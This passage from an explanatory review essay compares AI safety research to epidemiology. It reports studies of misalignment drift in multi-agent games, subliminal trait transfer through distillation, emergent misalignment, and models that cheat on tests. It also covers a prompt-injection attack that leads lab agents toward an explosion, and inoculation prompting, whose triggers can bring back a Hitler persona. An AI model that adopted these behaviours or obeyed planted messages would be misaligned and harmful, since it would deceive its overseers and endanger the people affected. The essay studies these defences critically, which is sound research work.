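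In these experiments any agent could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) instead placed 10,000 simulated agents on networks, using choice probabilities taken from four language models. On the network with the largest hubs, the median critical mass was 3% when the committed agents were at the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they were in the least connected positions. Hubs are therefore worth protecting whether a contagion is simple or complex.

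With randomly placed committed agents, most models were also easier to tip on a sparse network than in a fully mixed group. For Phi-4, the median share of committed agents needed fell from between 26% and 29% to between 10% and 13%. Llama 3.1 was an exception, since overturning its preferred conventions took more committed agents on the sparse networks. These results don't test Centola and Macy's advice about overlapping teams, because the networks link agents at random and so have little overlap of that kind.

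In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) object that the models had read about the naming game in training, recognised it, and reproduced the known outcome. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Ashery and colleagues answer that groups favoured certain names even when individual agents had no initial preference, and that small minorities could overturn conventions. Recall could well explain why groups reach agreement at all, but it is harder to see how it would explain why one group yields to a single agent while another holds out against a majority. The objection is still a good reason not to apply these percentages to agents doing unfamiliar work.

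### Contagion or a response to the game?

Agents can also change together because they face the same incentives. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents play social dilemmas, games in which a player can gain by exploiting others but everyone does better if all cooperate. In each of five rounds, the agents chatted and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after the game, they answered yes-or-no questionnaires about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism.

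In some games all three players had the same default instructions, which told them only that they were competitive game players and should follow the rules. In others, one default player faced a benevolent player and a malicious one, whose instructions were to win by any means necessary. The table shows how the default player's scores changed, in percentage points:

| Model | Agreeableness: three default players | Agreeableness: mixed group | "Ends justify means": three default players | "Ends justify means": mixed group |
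|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | −17 | −32 | +10 | +31 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −9 | −15 | +19 | +28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +4 | +3 | −7 | −7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | 0 | −3 | −2 |

Chang and colleagues call the drift "misalignment contagion", but Llama and DeepSeek drifted even in groups with no malicious player. The most likely explanation for their drift in those groups is the game itself, which rewards exploitation, although identical players could also have made each other worse. Qwen became less inclined to think that the ends justify the means, and gpt-oss hardly changed, so the effect does not hold for all models.

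The additional drift in mixed groups is better evidence of influence. For Llama, the four antisocial traits rose by an average of 25 points more in mixed groups than in groups of three default players. Even so, the default player may not have acquired the malicious player's disposition, since a player whose partner keeps exploiting it has an ordinary reason to stop cooperating. In one published transcript from a mixed group, the default player's behavior looked more like retaliation than infection, because it warned an opponent that had betrayed it, then defected against that opponent while continuing to cooperate with the other.

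When Chang and colleagues repeated the default player's instructions throughout the game, the drift got worse. Llama's agreeableness fell by 46 points instead of 32. They suggest this happened because the instructions leave out traits the model has by default, such as agreeableness. A simpler explanation is that the researchers were repeatedly telling the model to be competitive. When they added statements describing the model's original traits, agreeableness fell by only 6 points. This is promising, but the statements came from the same collection as the questionnaires, so the scores may have improved more than the behaviour did.

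Two further experiments could distinguish transmission from a response to the game. Researchers could replace the malicious player with a program that makes the same moves but sends no messages. If the default player drifts just as much, the moves are responsible, and the malicious player's messages aren't needed to explain the drift. Researchers could also put a player that has drifted, with its context intact, into a new group of default players. If its new partners drift more than they would with a player that hasn't drifted, the change can pass from one agent to the next. Counting how many of those partners go on to affect others would begin to show whether the change can sustain itself.

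## Do models catch traits from one another through training?

The players that turned hostile in Chang and colleagues' games still had their original weights, so clearing their contexts would have restored them. Training changes the weights, so its effects last and are present in every copy of the trained model. Developers now routinely train models on text that other models wrote, which can pass on those models' tendencies, sometimes through text that seems unrelated to those tendencies.

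### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In distillation, a student model learns from text that a teacher model has written, from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token (a word, part of a word or a number), or both. Developers mostly use distillation to make a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one.

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that students can also acquire traits that their training text never mentions, and called this subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher to love a certain animal, such as owls, and asked it to continue short lists of random numbers. They kept only the replies that consisted entirely of numbers in the right format. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model, without the instruction about owls, on those replies. When they asked this student for its favourite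 animal, it named owls more often than it had before this training. They also found that traits could transfer through computer code and written-out reasoning, and that a student could acquire misaligned behaviour as well as harmless preferences.

The filter rules out the simplest explanation, that the teacher mentioned owls. Cloud and colleagues also checked for subtler hints, but neither AI judges nor models given the lists as examples in their context could identify the trait (recounted in Hadley and Gultepe, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*). A prompt worm works when an agent reads it, but reading these lists did not seem to be enough. Shuffling the numbers across the teacher's replies sharply reduced transfer, which suggests that their order mattered too.

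The strength of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats. When they adjusted all of the student's weights, it named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained only a very small add-on to the weights (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), it did so 87% of the time. They chose the most favourable learning rate for each method, so a developer who wasn't trying to transfer the preference might see less of it. A greater variety of lists also increased transfer, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect.

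Researchers have observed subliminal learning when training all of a model's weights, so the conclusion Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) reached in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, that it depends on LoRA, now looks too strong. But they also found that a preference in the weights can stay hidden in most contexts. They trained one student with standing instructions that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same instructions, it named wolves 98% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. It did so 13% of the time with no instructions, and 1% with instructions that called it Qwen, its real name. A developer who tested the student under the wrong instructions would have missed the preference.

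### Why matching numbers can change a preference

Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation for the case in which teacher and student start with the same weights. Suppose a little training gives the teacher its trait by changing its weights by a. This also changes its output on an unrelated task by about Ja, where the matrix J records how much each output responds to each weight. The student now takes one small training step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's. If training minimises the squared difference between the outputs, the student's weights change by

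Δ = ηJᵀ(Ja)

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the student moves in the same direction:

a · Δ = η aᵀJᵀJa = η|Ja|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. It moves towards that change unless the change had no effect on the unrelated outputs. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive a version of this result for networks that recognise handwritten digits.

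Suppose, for example, that a model has only two weights, u and v, both starting at zero. Its liking for cats is u + v, and it produces the number 2u + v. Training raises both of the teacher's weights by 0.1, so its liking for cats becomes 0.2 and its number 0.3. A student trained to match this number will change u twice as much as v, because u affects the number twice as much. If one step raises u by 0.06 and v by 0.03, the student's liking for cats rises by 0.09, even though it was trained only on the number.

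In a differently built model, the number might be 2u − 3v. The same kind of step would raise u by 0.06 and lower v by 0.09, so the liking for cats would fall by 0.03. Without a shared starting point, the argument no longer shows which way the student will move.

Even with a shared start, the argument covers only one small step and doesn't predict the size of the effect. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested the effect over a full course of training. Their network had ten outputs for the ten digits and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to read digits using only the ten, and the student learned to match only the teacher's other three, on images of random noise. The student could then read 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing.

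The student's training steps were almost unrelated to digit reading, with an average cosine of 0.0075 between each step and the direction that improves it, but 78% of them pointed slightly towards better digit reading. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. This supports the explanation, though the test was somewhat lopsided because they left unchanged the steps that pointed away from better digit reading, which would lower accuracy by itself.

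### How wide is the host range?

A virus's host range is the set of species it can infect. The host range of subliminal learning at first seemed to include only models with the same starting weights as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues got mostly negative results when the teacher and student came from different base models, and two papers from 2026 suggested why.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction to love cats acts much like adding a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Training on the teacher's lists gives the student a similar vector. Transfer almost disappeared when they cancelled the vector in the teacher while it wrote its lists, and still occurred when they added the vector without the instruction. On this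 account, transfer between different models fails because each represents cats in its own way. Steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting the numbers that another model, Qwen, wrote under the same trait.

Hadley and Gultepe asked whether the link between the animal and the numbers is meaningful or accidental. A cat-loving model might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, a connection any model trained on human text could make. Or the link might be an accident of one model's weights. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken meaningful links but create more accidental ones that the teacher and student share. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, so accidental links probably matter a good deal, although the result doesn't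 rule out meaningful ones.

The two papers disagree about students whose teachers had been given an instruction. Hadley and Gultepe found no sign of a steering vector in these students. They looked for a vector derived from requests to talk about cats, whereas Blank and colleagues used the shift that the instruction itself produced, which may explain part of the disagreement. It would not explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on lists from such teachers.

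In October 2026, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, reported transfer between models that shared neither starting weights, training data nor architecture. They trained thousands of students on filtered lists of numbers and compared them with control students, whose lists came from a model without the preference. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical gain among those students:

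| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, which differ in architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

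Every percentage in the middle column is well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared starting point, though it is much larger with one. The last column makes the weaker pairings look stronger than they are because it excludes every student that failed to beat the controls.

The experiments also differ in ways that could explain why Tang and colleagues found what others had missed. Most of their detailed work used 160-million-parameter models that had not been trained to chat, while the earlier studies used much larger chat models. They measured small changes in probability, which can show up before a student names the animal. They tried many training settings and looked for unusually strong results, which an average would hide. Their strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that made the students generally worse at language, although transfer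 was detectable well before that point.

The signal may also have been cruder in these small models. Tang and colleagues made up lists that matched only how often the teacher began a reply with each number, and these preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5–36% in OLMo. A pattern this simple may be easier for an unrelated model to pick up than one that depends on the order of the numbers. Pythia and OLMo also divide text into tokens in similar ways, so the experiment didn't rule out that transfer requires a shared tokeniser.

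Traits pass between models more easily when the training signal contains some meaning. In phantom transfer, the teacher model answers ordinary requests in words, and a filter removes any answer that refers to its favourite subject. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites an experiment in which answers that were merely concise passed a bias to models from other families. Feng and colleagues report that later work found subtle traces of the preference in such answers, and that AI judges and people could often spot them.

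Tang and colleagues also tested a form of distillation in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The preference passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. This is easier to explain than transfer through number lists, because a teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability even where the text never mentions bears. When the researchers left animal names out of the training signal, almost none of the preference passed from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. A developer who filters only the text would not prevent this kind of transfer.

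Epidemiologists distinguish how infectious a host is from how susceptible it is, and that distinction does fit these results, since models seem to differ in both respects. Tang and colleagues took snapshots of a model at different points in its original training and used each as both teacher and student. A formula that multiplied a teacher factor by a student factor, with a correction for how close together the snapshots were, accounted for 95–98% of the variation in Pythia. In the tests with probabilities, the smallest Pythia passed its preference to every larger model up to 2.8 billion parameters but acquired little from any of them. So a developer can't judge how well a model would teach others by how well it teaches copies of itself.

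### A trait without a source

Student models often acquire a different trait from their teacher's, whereas a virus spreads by copying itself. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on the outputs of teachers with favourite colours, cities or animals, then measured how much more likely each possible answer had become. In 75% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise a student's preference for green more than its preference for emerald.

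Sometimes the student picks up the teacher's subject but not its attitude towards that subject. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers that loved cats with teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-lovers named cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-haters 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The teacher's attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as a favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and only 3% when the teacher hated it. Which of these patterns a trait followed would matter a great deal if the trait were something a developer cared about, such as a dislike of deception.

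A teacher may not be necessary. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used lists from an ordinary random number generator. They first trained a student on all the numbers and estimated which ones pushed it towards or away from naming elephants as its favourite animal. Then they trained a new student on the same lists but ignored some of the numbers that pushed it away from elephants, and it came to prefer elephants. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between versions of one model that differed only in their random starting weights or the order of their training data.

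The choice of numbers was deliberate, and a random choice would be unlikely to have the same effect. But the result shows that a student can acquire a preference from data even when no earlier model had it. Another method, logit-linear selection, does something similar with existing pairs of answers. It keeps the pairs that fit a model's output probabilities better when the model is told to have the trait. In both cases, the choice of data creates the trait, so tracing it back to a first case would be pointless.

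### Infection or inheritance?

The infection metaphor also obscures the developer's role. Models running side by side don't change each other's weights unless somebody trains one on the other's output. The developer decides which teacher model to use, what to ask it, which answers to keep and how to train the student. Some of these decisions may be careless, as when a developer collects web pages without knowing which models wrote them, but they are still chances to prevent the transfer.

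Because the change is in the weights, it also matters whether one counts the model or each session as the host. If a developer trains one student and runs it in 10,000 sessions, all of them have the trait, but only one transfer has taken place. Resetting a session won't remove the trait, and isolating sessions won't protect new ones, so the developer has to retrain or replace the model.

A student model that acquires a trait is a dead-end host unless somebody uses it as a teacher. Suppose one affected student in five goes on to teach 20 others, and half of those acquire the trait. Each affected student then causes an average of 0.2 × 20 × 0.5 = 2 new cases, so the reproduction number, R0, is 2. One could therefore calculate R0 for models, but the first two factors would describe what developers choose to do.

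Inheritance is a better comparison in these respects. A student gets the trait while somebody is making it, usually from an identifiable parent, and keeps it afterwards. The developer's position is like that of a breeder, who chooses the parents and decides which offspring will have offspring of their own. Someone who wants to know where a trait came from needs a pedigree, a record of which models' outputs went into each model's training. (The two comparisons overlap, since some infections pass from mother to child before or during birth.)

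But children inherit copies of their parents' genes, while distillation gives the student none of the teacher's weights. Subliminal learning works best when the student starts with the same weights the teacher started with, which makes the two more like identical twins than parent and child. An instruction brings out a tendency in one twin, and the training data brings it out in the other. Inheritance also doesn't explain why the student of an emerald-loving teacher would prefer green.

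### Why emergent misalignment isn't contagion

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour far more broadly. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this by accident when a model they had trained to write insecure code became misaligned in ways that had nothing to do with code. The misalignment spreads across topics within a single model, whereas an epidemic model describes spread across a population, so people who describe emergent misalignment as spreading are using the word in a different sense.

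Researchers have found some evidence of how this generalisation works. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes several studies that found internal features resembling a misaligned character. Narrow training seems to strengthen such a feature, which then affects the model's answers on many subjects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before the narrow training could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. This suggests that which questions it answers badly depends partly on what the model was like before that training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) nevertheless describes the reason the training generalises so broadly as an open question.

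Emergent misalignment differs from subliminal learning, though the two are easy to confuse because both produce behaviour that the training data doesn't directly show. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on insecure code, which is itself an example of bad behaviour, extends that behaviour to other situations. In subliminal learning, a model can pick up a love of owls from lists of numbers, which aren't examples of that preference. The two also seem to respond differently to the same kind of precaution. Feng and colleagues cite work in which a penalty for departing from the original model kept misalignment narrow, but in their own experiments, similar restrictions on how far a student could change made hidden preferences transfer more strongly. A developer who treated both as the same disease might therefore make one worse while trying to prevent the other.

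A model that becomes broadly misaligned after narrow training may then serve as a teacher, and its student may acquire the misalignment by training on unrelated data. Only the student's training involves transfer between models. Measures against the teacher's original misalignment, such as inoculation prompting, change how a model generalises, even when their names come from medicine.

### The reproduction number of model collapse

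Training on AI-written text can also harm a model without passing on any particular preference. If each generation of a model learns only from text written by the one before, rare words and ideas disappear and the quality of its output declines, which researchers call model collapse. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) describes this with an SIR model of two populations, training datasets and AI models. Each can contaminate the other. Both can "recover" through filtering or retraining, and in Wang's preferred version they can later become contaminated again.

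The reproduction number comes from a next-generation matrix:

R0 = √[ β_D β_M / ((γ_D + μ_D)(γ_M + μ_M)) ]

Here β_D is the rate at which models contaminate data and β_M the rate at which data contaminates models. The γs are the rates of recovery and the μs the rates at which old data and models go out of use. Wang worked out three scenarios, with μ_D = 0.02 and μ_M = 0.03 per month in each:

| | Optimistic | Baseline | Pessimistic |
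|---|---|---|---|
| β_D | 0.201 | 0.216 | 0.231 |
| γ_D | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.020 |
| β_M | 0.240 | 0.340 | 0.380 |
| γ_M | 0.150 | 0.060 | 0.020 |
| R0 | 1.10 | 2.62 | 6.63 |

Wang's baseline scenario gives model collapse an R0 of 2.62, which a headline could easily misreport as a finding. Wang calls these numbers "conditional scenario outputs, not ecosystem measurements", and the estimate of γ_D, the rate at which people clean contaminated data, shows why. Wang multiplied the share of AI text that detectors catch (about 85%) by the share of platforms that use them (about 12%). The result, roughly 0.10, is a proportion of text, and the calculation doesn't show that platforms remove that much every month.

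More seriously, Wang estimated β_D by fitting a growth rate to six data points on how common AI text was between 2023 and 2025, and assumed that contagion caused the growth. But AI text also becomes more common when more people use AI to write, whatever the models' training data contained. This is the same mistake as estimating R from a growing number of agents that all find the same shortcut unaided.

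The baseline scenario doesn't quite reproduce the growth it was based on, either. Wang estimated β_D with a single-population formula, from figures that imply contamination doubles about every seven months. In the full two-population model, the same parameters make it double about every four months. Lowering the two transmission rates until the full model matches the original growth would give an R0 of about 1.95. Wang acknowledges that the formula is an approximation, and the difference hardly matters for an illustration, but it would matter if somebody used the baseline R0 of 2.62 to decide how much filtering was enough.

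The equations also assume that every model and data collection mixes evenly with the rest. They explained about 97% of the variation in Wang's simulations of a densely connected network. That fell to 29% when a fifth of the models had ten times as much influence as the others. A few companies' models probably produce a large share of the AI text online, so the second case may be more realistic.

It is also unclear whether contamination should count as an infection. Wang treats a data collection as infected once its share of AI text passes some threshold, but the damage depends on how large that share is. In experiments with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Wang repeatedly trained a fresh copy on text from the previous generation and measured its perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text. After seven generations on AI text alone, perplexity had risen from 33.5 to 126.9.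 When half of each generation's training text was real, it rose only to 35.9. The real text prevented most of the harm even though nobody had detected or removed any of the AI text. An SIR model can represent this only by counting diluted data as recovered, although the data contains just as much AI text as before.

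## What do immunity and herd protection mean for AI systems?

People who recover from measles rarely catch it again, because their immune systems keep cells that recognise the virus and respond quickly if it returns. This protection depends on a memory, works only against measles, and belongs to one person. AI safety researchers also write about immunity, vaccines and inoculation, but they use these words for at least four different kinds of protection:

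| Protection | What persists | What it works against | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that refuses | A tendency in the weights | Many kinds of request, but unevenly | Further training, or an attack unlike those in its safety training |
| A warning in the context | A piece of text | Whatever the model takes the warning to cover | Clearing the context or deleting the text |
| A training method, such as inoculation prompting | A link in the weights between a behaviour and a training prompt | The behaviour that the developer named | Prompts that affect the model in a similar way |
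| A patch to every copy | Changed weights or software | The weakness that the developer found | A different weakness, or a copy that misses the update |

A model gets its tendency to refuse from training, whether or not anyone has attacked it, much as people are naturally resistant to Dutch elm disease. A warning can be more like immunity after an illness, because an agent can write one after an attack, as one did in one of Das and colleagues' tests. But deleting that warning from the shared memory would have left every later session exposed again.

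A patch has no good counterpart in medicine. When a developer fixes a weakness by changing the weights behind a service, every new session is protected at once, including sessions of agents that nobody has attacked. But copies of the old weights that people have downloaded remain vulnerable, and the developer usually can't update them.

### Warnings and false memories

*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory in which seven agents worked together on a research project. Partway through the project, the researchers sent one agent a message meant to make the group cause an explosion. Agents that believed the message often passed it on.

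The researchers tested two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version. The first was a general safety instruction. The second was a "vaccine", a false memory in which the agent had once received a malicious request and dealt with it safely. The passive versions covered only caution or refusal, while the active versions also covered stopping the spread, for instance by warning colleagues. The false memories were not specific to the attack, as they involved quite different requests, such as sending the laboratory's microscope to an outside address.

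| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% |
| Active instruction | 87.8% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% |

Peigné and colleagues recommend active vaccines for high-risk settings. But in 180 runs of each, active vaccines prevented only four more explosions than active instructions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more. GPT-4o mini avoided the explosion in half of its runs with either no defence or the passive vaccine, and in 86% with the active vaccine. With one version of the larger GPT-4o, the passive vaccine prevented every explosion.

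The "tax" in the title is the loss of cooperation that came with these defences. In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents harmless but unusual instructions in 5,400 trials and counted how often they complied. Protected agents tended to comply less, although not in every model. An agent that treats another agent's odd request as an attack has something like an allergy. The test covered only odd requests, so protected agents might still cooperate normally on routine work. Even so, a defence can lower a payload's adoption probability simply by making agents less likely to do anything another agent asks, and a company that measured only the explosions would miss this.

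Safety instructions may even backfire. In medicine, harm caused by treatment is called iatrogenic. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) applies this idea to groups of ten AI agents in 1,584 simulations. The agents played residents of a facility where an authority figure became increasingly coercive, and Fukui varied how many of them were instructed to refuse harmful acts and protect the vulnerable. With more such agents, groups speaking English scored 1.8 standard deviations lower on an index of "collective pathology", but groups speaking Japanese scored 0.8 higher. The benefit in English appeared in all three model families tested, while the reversal in Japanese depended on the model.

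The index is a crude measure of harm. It rises when more of the agents' utterances contain private thoughts or sexual terms and falls when more contain protective language. Software counts most of these by keyword, which can't distinguish an agent that takes part in sexual coercion from one that uses the term to object to it. The safety instruction was also in English in every run, so the reversal may have come from mixing languages and not from Japanese itself. Still, the reversal is a good reason for a company to test a safety instruction in each language and model it uses.

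### Inoculation prompting

Developers often have training data that teaches something useful along with something they don't want. For example, a set of programming solutions might be well written but cheat on the tests. Two 2025 papers with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, one by Tan, Woodruff and colleagues and the other by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, proposed a remedy. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts, trains the model as usual, and then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

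Tan and colleagues demonstrated this by training GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with an added instruction saying that the model always spoke Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. They also trained models on three datasets that normally cause emergent misalignment. Adding the same instruction to each dataset, describing the assistant as malicious, greatly reduced the misalignment.

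The usual explanation is that the instruction explains the bad behaviour away. Training changes a model most when the training text surprises it. Suppose a model must either cheat or not, and already gives cheating a probability p. Under the standard training rule, each example of cheating pushes the model towards cheating with a strength of

1 − p

If p is 0.01, the push is 0.99. If an instruction to cheat raises p to 0.9, the push is only 0.1. The model then learns much less from the example, and part of what it learns is how to behave when given that instruction.

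Several results support this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction describing the unwanted behaviour worked, while a similar one without the description failed. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was Bob then inoculated it against Spanish, although the instruction didn't mention the language. A similar test, with a character called Alice who used capitals, worked less well. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which produced more of the behaviour before training generally protected better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. But small changes in wording could matter a lot. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond" that way.

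Inoculation prompting does not resemble an immune response. A vaccine presents a harmless form of a pathogen so that the body learns to recognise and fight the real one. Inoculation prompting trains the model on the bad behaviour at full strength, with an instruction meant to make it learn as little as possible from it. The model gains no ability to detect that behaviour in others, and the explanation gives no reason to expect it to resist later training on the same data without the instruction. One could test this by giving inoculated and ordinary models the same second round of training. If inoculation works like a vaccine, the inoculated models should pick up the behaviour more slowly.

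Developers already use the method. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Anthropic in which it reduced emergent misalignment from cheating by 75–90% in the company's own reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used it in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. The same paper cites evidence that the method only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning. One difficulty is that the model writes its own training examples, so an instruction that permits cheating can lead it to try cheating more often.

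### Bringing the behaviour back

When someone immune to measles is exposed to it again, their body fights the virus, but an inoculated model can misbehave when a prompt resembles the one used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked in the same format as those answers. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time, but restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in those seven. Some of them also identified as Hitler after an instruction with the opposite meaning. With a different inoculation prompt, only instructions very close to it brought the persona back, so the size of the problem varies a lot.

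In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026), small inoculated models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time by default and 48.1% of the time when told to be malicious. That increase alone is hard to interpret, because an ordinary model may also obey an instruction to be malicious. Dubiński and colleagues provide better evidence from models trained on insecure code. Telling an inoculated model to be honest or to seek the truth made some of its answers misaligned, but did not do so for the original GPT-4.1.

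A developer can't reliably find these triggers by looking for similar wording. Kwon and colleagues compared the models' internal activations under various prompts with their activations during the inoculated training. In the smaller of their two models, activation similarity predicted which prompts would bring misalignment back better than text similarity did (rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.67). For a harmless trait, writing in capitals, text similarity didn't help predict which prompts would bring it back.

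Later versions of the method make the behaviour harder to bring back. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (*Don't Inoculate Everything*, 2026) set aside a small number of clean examples, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training, and paired them with ordinary prompts instead of the inoculation prompt. The models showed less of the unwanted behaviour and kept more of what the developer wanted. But if examples of the bad behaviour got into the clean set, the models showed much more of it.

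Even with a version of that improvement, typing the inoculation prompt made one Qwen model give misaligned answers 32% of the time. Africa and Holmes replaced the prompt with a specially trained token that users can't type, and the rate fell to 0.1%. Their method failed for sycophancy and harassment, and their analysis suggests it stops users from triggering the behaviour without removing it from the model. An attacker with the weights could still recover part of it in two of the three models. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which uses a special token at an earlier stage of training, also found that English synonyms for the token often brought misaligned behaviour back.

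### Preventative steering

Preventative steering applies the same idea to a model's activations instead of its prompt. It uses a persona vector, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as the difference between a model's average activations when it shows a trait and when it doesn't. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 that developers add this vector while training a model on data that might teach it the trait. Because the vector already moves the model towards the trait, training pushes the weights less in that direction. Developers remove the vector before anyone uses the model.

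Preventative steering doesn't require an instruction that brings out the trait, which is useful when a model refuses to show it or doesn't yet know how. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases. Preventative steering worked in two, while inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods. Their own method, a removable set of extra weights trained to show the trait, worked in all three, but versions that preserved more of the wanted behaviour also tended to let through more of the unwanted behaviour.

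Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, found that steering could affect a model's refusals more than the trait it was supposed to prevent. They trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination, meaning invented facts, and then measured how often harmful requests from a standard test succeeded:

| Model | Hallucination score with the strongest steering | Harmful requests that succeeded without steering | With the strongest steering |
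|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The steering left most of the hallucination in place but made the models refuse far more often. A separate test on Llama, using data that encouraged sycophancy, had the opposite result, with successful harmful requests rising from 8.2% to 11.9%. The models' scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed both effects. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

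Without steering, harmful requests to the same Llama model succeeded 61% of the time after training on the hallucination data, but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Neither dataset was meant to teach the model to comply with harmful requests. These results suggest that a developer can accidentally weaken one kind of immunity, the model's tendency to refuse, while working on something else.

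### Traits that nobody has named

An immune system can respond to a virus that no doctor has identified, but inoculation prompting and preventative steering require the developer to know which trait to describe or measure. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (2026) that this is a serious weakness against subliminal learning, in which the training data contains no visible sign of the trait.

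Their alternative starts by using one teacher to generate several unrelated datasets and training a separate copy of the same student on each. A hidden trait should change every student in much the same way, while the skills they learn should vary with the dataset. Suppose three students move by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 8 and 5 in the direction of some useful skill. The average change is five times larger for the skill, but dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and about 0.8 for the skill, so the trait stands out. The developer can exaggerate that direction to see what it does, and then remove it.

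The method recovered animal preferences without being given them in advance, and removing those preferences hardly affected performance on the tasks. It is unclear how well it would work for more complicated traits, such as a tendency to deceive. The method always produces some direction, even if there is no hidden trait, so someone still has to work out what the direction means.

To "immunise" a model against harmful fine-tuning, a developer alters it before releasing its weights so that people who download it will find it harder to train its safeguards away. This protects against changes to the weights, not against prompts. An attacker who has the weights can keep training, so the useful measure is how much more data and computing the attacker needs.

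### The herd immunity threshold

People who are not immune to a disease can still benefit from the immunity of those around them, because chains of infection keep running into people who can't pass it on. The share of immune people that this requires follows directly from R0. If a share v of the population is immune and everybody mixes evenly, a share v of each case's contacts goes to waste, so

R = R0(1 − v)

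Chains of infection die out when R is below 1, which means when

v > 1 − 1/R0

Suppose an affected agent makes four contacts before it recovers, and each has a 50% chance of leading to adoption. Then R0 = 4 × 0.5 = 2, and the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/2 = 50%. If 60% of the agents are immune, R falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and a single case leads to a cluster of about five cases on average.

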